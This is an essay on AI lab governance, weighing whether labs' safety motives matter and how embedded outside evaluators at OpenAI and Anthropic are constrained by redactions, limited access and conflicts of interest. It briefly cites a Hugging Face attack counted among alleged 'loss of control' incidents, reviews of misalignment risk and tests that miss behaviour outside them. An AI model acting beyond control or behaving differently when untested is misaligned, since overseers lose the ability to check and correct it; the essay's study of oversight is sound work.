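The difference in motive matters to a regulator. Suppose a lab's tests prevent $100 million of expected harm a year, and a law requiring them would cost $30 million a year to enforce. While the tests are profitable, the law achieves nothing, because the lab would run them whatever its motive. Once the tests lose money, the law is worth its cost only if there is more than a 30% chance that the lab is like Lab B and would stop testing.

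Incentives are easier to observe than motives, so a regulator could watch the $10 million and ignore motives for as long as the incentive lasts. It also helps to ask how secure the benefit is. If banks were certain to pay for caution forever, nobody would need to know the labs' motives. But a regulator who waits for the benefit to disappear may learn from an accident that Lab B's caution depended on it.

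Forecasts based on motive can also be wrong. Lab A's founders may retire or decide that the tests are useless. Lab B may continue testing for a year or two because it hopes the banks will become interested again or because stopping would make headlines.

Amodei's recent exchange with Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, is more useful as a pair of forecasts than as a dispute about character. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic is, citing its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its dropped promise to pause, among other things. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including heavy filtering of biology requests and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He added that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

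Both lists can be accurate. Amodei's suggests that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, and Calvin's suggests that this willingness has limits. Some items are better evidence than others of what Anthropic will do next. Amodei mentioned a contribution of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund, but a past gift is weak evidence about the next decision. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies is stronger evidence, because Anthropic has to renew it every year and forgoes the revenue each time. Even so, it doesn't clearly show concern about dangerous AI, because Amodei also wants America to stay ahead of China.

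### When sincerity is no comfort

Ben Thompson thinks that Anthropic means what it says about safety, and this worries him. His argument in Stratechery goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic believes that it alone takes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, seriously enough to handle the danger.
2. A company that believes this will regard its own control over AI as a form of safety, and will sincerely find a safety reason for decisions that also suit its business.
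3. Superintelligence could give such a company power to rival a state's.
4. The company's sincerity therefore makes it more dangerous.

Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and was often right, though people can decline to buy a phone. He calls the history of brilliant people who were sure they knew what humanity needed "a sordid one", because they used their good intentions to justify bad acts to themselves. C. S. Lewis made a similar point in an essay on punishment. He wrote that a robber baron may eventually have enough money, but people who torment us for our own good have the approval of their conscience and no reason to stop.

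The first premise is the weakest. Thompson infers it largely from Anthropic's plan, soon withdrawn, to secretly make Fable worse at helping people develop frontier models. In the same month Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models, which doesn't fit well with wanting the final say. Thompson could answer that Anthropic disputed the government's order to cut off foreign users. Even if all his premises are true, they show only that a sincere company with enormous power is dangerous, not that an insincere one would be safer. An insincere company would also want the power, and would ignore any danger to other people that didn't affect its profits. The argument is better taken as a reason to keep any company from becoming so powerful.

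Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, and says he can't say the same of Sam Altman or Elon Musk. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commerce. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them when they get in its way.

Karpf's main objection would stand even if safety came first at Anthropic. He thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape the rules that govern it, however good its leaders' intentions are. He would rather see government enforce the rules, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

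Amodei didn't ask for Anthropic to set the pace alone. But if the labs agree on limits first, governments will probably start from the labs' draft, and Karpf objects to that. We can't tell from his objection whom to prefer in the meantime. Until a law sets the pace, the labs set it by default, and it would be strange not to care whether they are worried.

Thompson fears that a sincere Anthropic would be too convinced of its views to compromise, while Karpf expects it to compromise when money is at stake. Karpf's forecast would look worse if Anthropic kept an expensive commitment against its investors' wishes, and Thompson's would look worse if it abandoned one to protect its sales.

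Sincerity still has value under both arguments. Lab A keeps taking a precaution that is no longer profitable, even when nobody is checking. If both labs learn that their tests miss dangerous models, Lab A will want better tests, whereas Lab B will want them only if customers might find out. But sincerity doesn't predict good judgment, and a founder with a convenient belief may be slow to accept evidence against it, so it matters a great deal whether a lab lets outsiders contradict it.

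### Outside checks in place of trust

Airline passengers seldom ask whether the airline's executives are afraid of crashes, because inspectors can examine the aircraft and ground any that are unsafe. If outsiders could see everything in an AI lab, publish what they found and stop what was dangerous, the lab's motives would matter about as little.

In September, Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this access matters because the attack on Hugging Face arose long before any model was ready for release, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

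OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company. The terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, which it says is not "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months.

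None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the assessments and that no standards for them exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI and so has its own interest. The most serious criticism is that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which an outsider who doubts its motives would want checked first. Mowshowitz notes this gap in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the choice of assessors.

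Evaluators with extensive access may still be unable to publish what they see. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent part of the autumn examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish this finding, although it was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

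Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The redactions are thus a safety measure with a private benefit, and only someone who has read the missing passages can judge whether the safety reason would have been enough on its own. Readers could, however, trust a third party with no stake in Anthropic to read the passages and report on them.

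The terms for outside reviewers have improved over the year. In June METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing. Transluce has editorial control, but it must accept redactions and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

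Evaluators have motives too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture and that Anthropic pays for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude. The arrangement reminds Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fraction of what lab staff at the next desk earn will end up applying for jobs at the lab.

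Refusing payment, as Transluce does, removes only some of the pressure. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack together, stood by their findings. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring labs from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They wanted both to inform the public and to keep labs willing to invite outside investigators, and a reader can't easily tell how much the second aim compromised the first.

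None of these evaluators can stop a lab, but OpenAI's safety committee can. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay to a model twice and met no pushback. This is better than a power nobody has used, but outsiders don't know when the delays happened or why. The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September calls for independent evaluation but is voluntary. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a lawsuit can punish harm that has already happened, which may be enough to deter smaller harms.

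A law that required safety tests in advance could make even Lab B run them, if inspectors saw enough. Lab B saves $5 million a year by secretly dropping its tests. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, any fine above $10 million makes dropping the tests unprofitable. If they see so little that the chance is one in 50, the fine has to exceed $250 million. Narrow access therefore weakens the law as well as the evaluators' work.

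Even if outsiders had full access, some decisions would still depend on the lab's judgment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests make it very difficult to learn much about how a model behaves outside them. Experts who see the same evidence can also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When it is that unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone at the lab has to decide whether to continue before the outside review is finished, and a person worried about the risk will stop sooner than one focused on the launch date.

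Outsiders also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Under Apollo's agreement, its team can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the researchers' former colleagues a new reason to be careful about what they say. If an engineer notices something odd in a training run that no evaluator has asked about, the public's protection depends on whether she thinks her managers want to hear about it.
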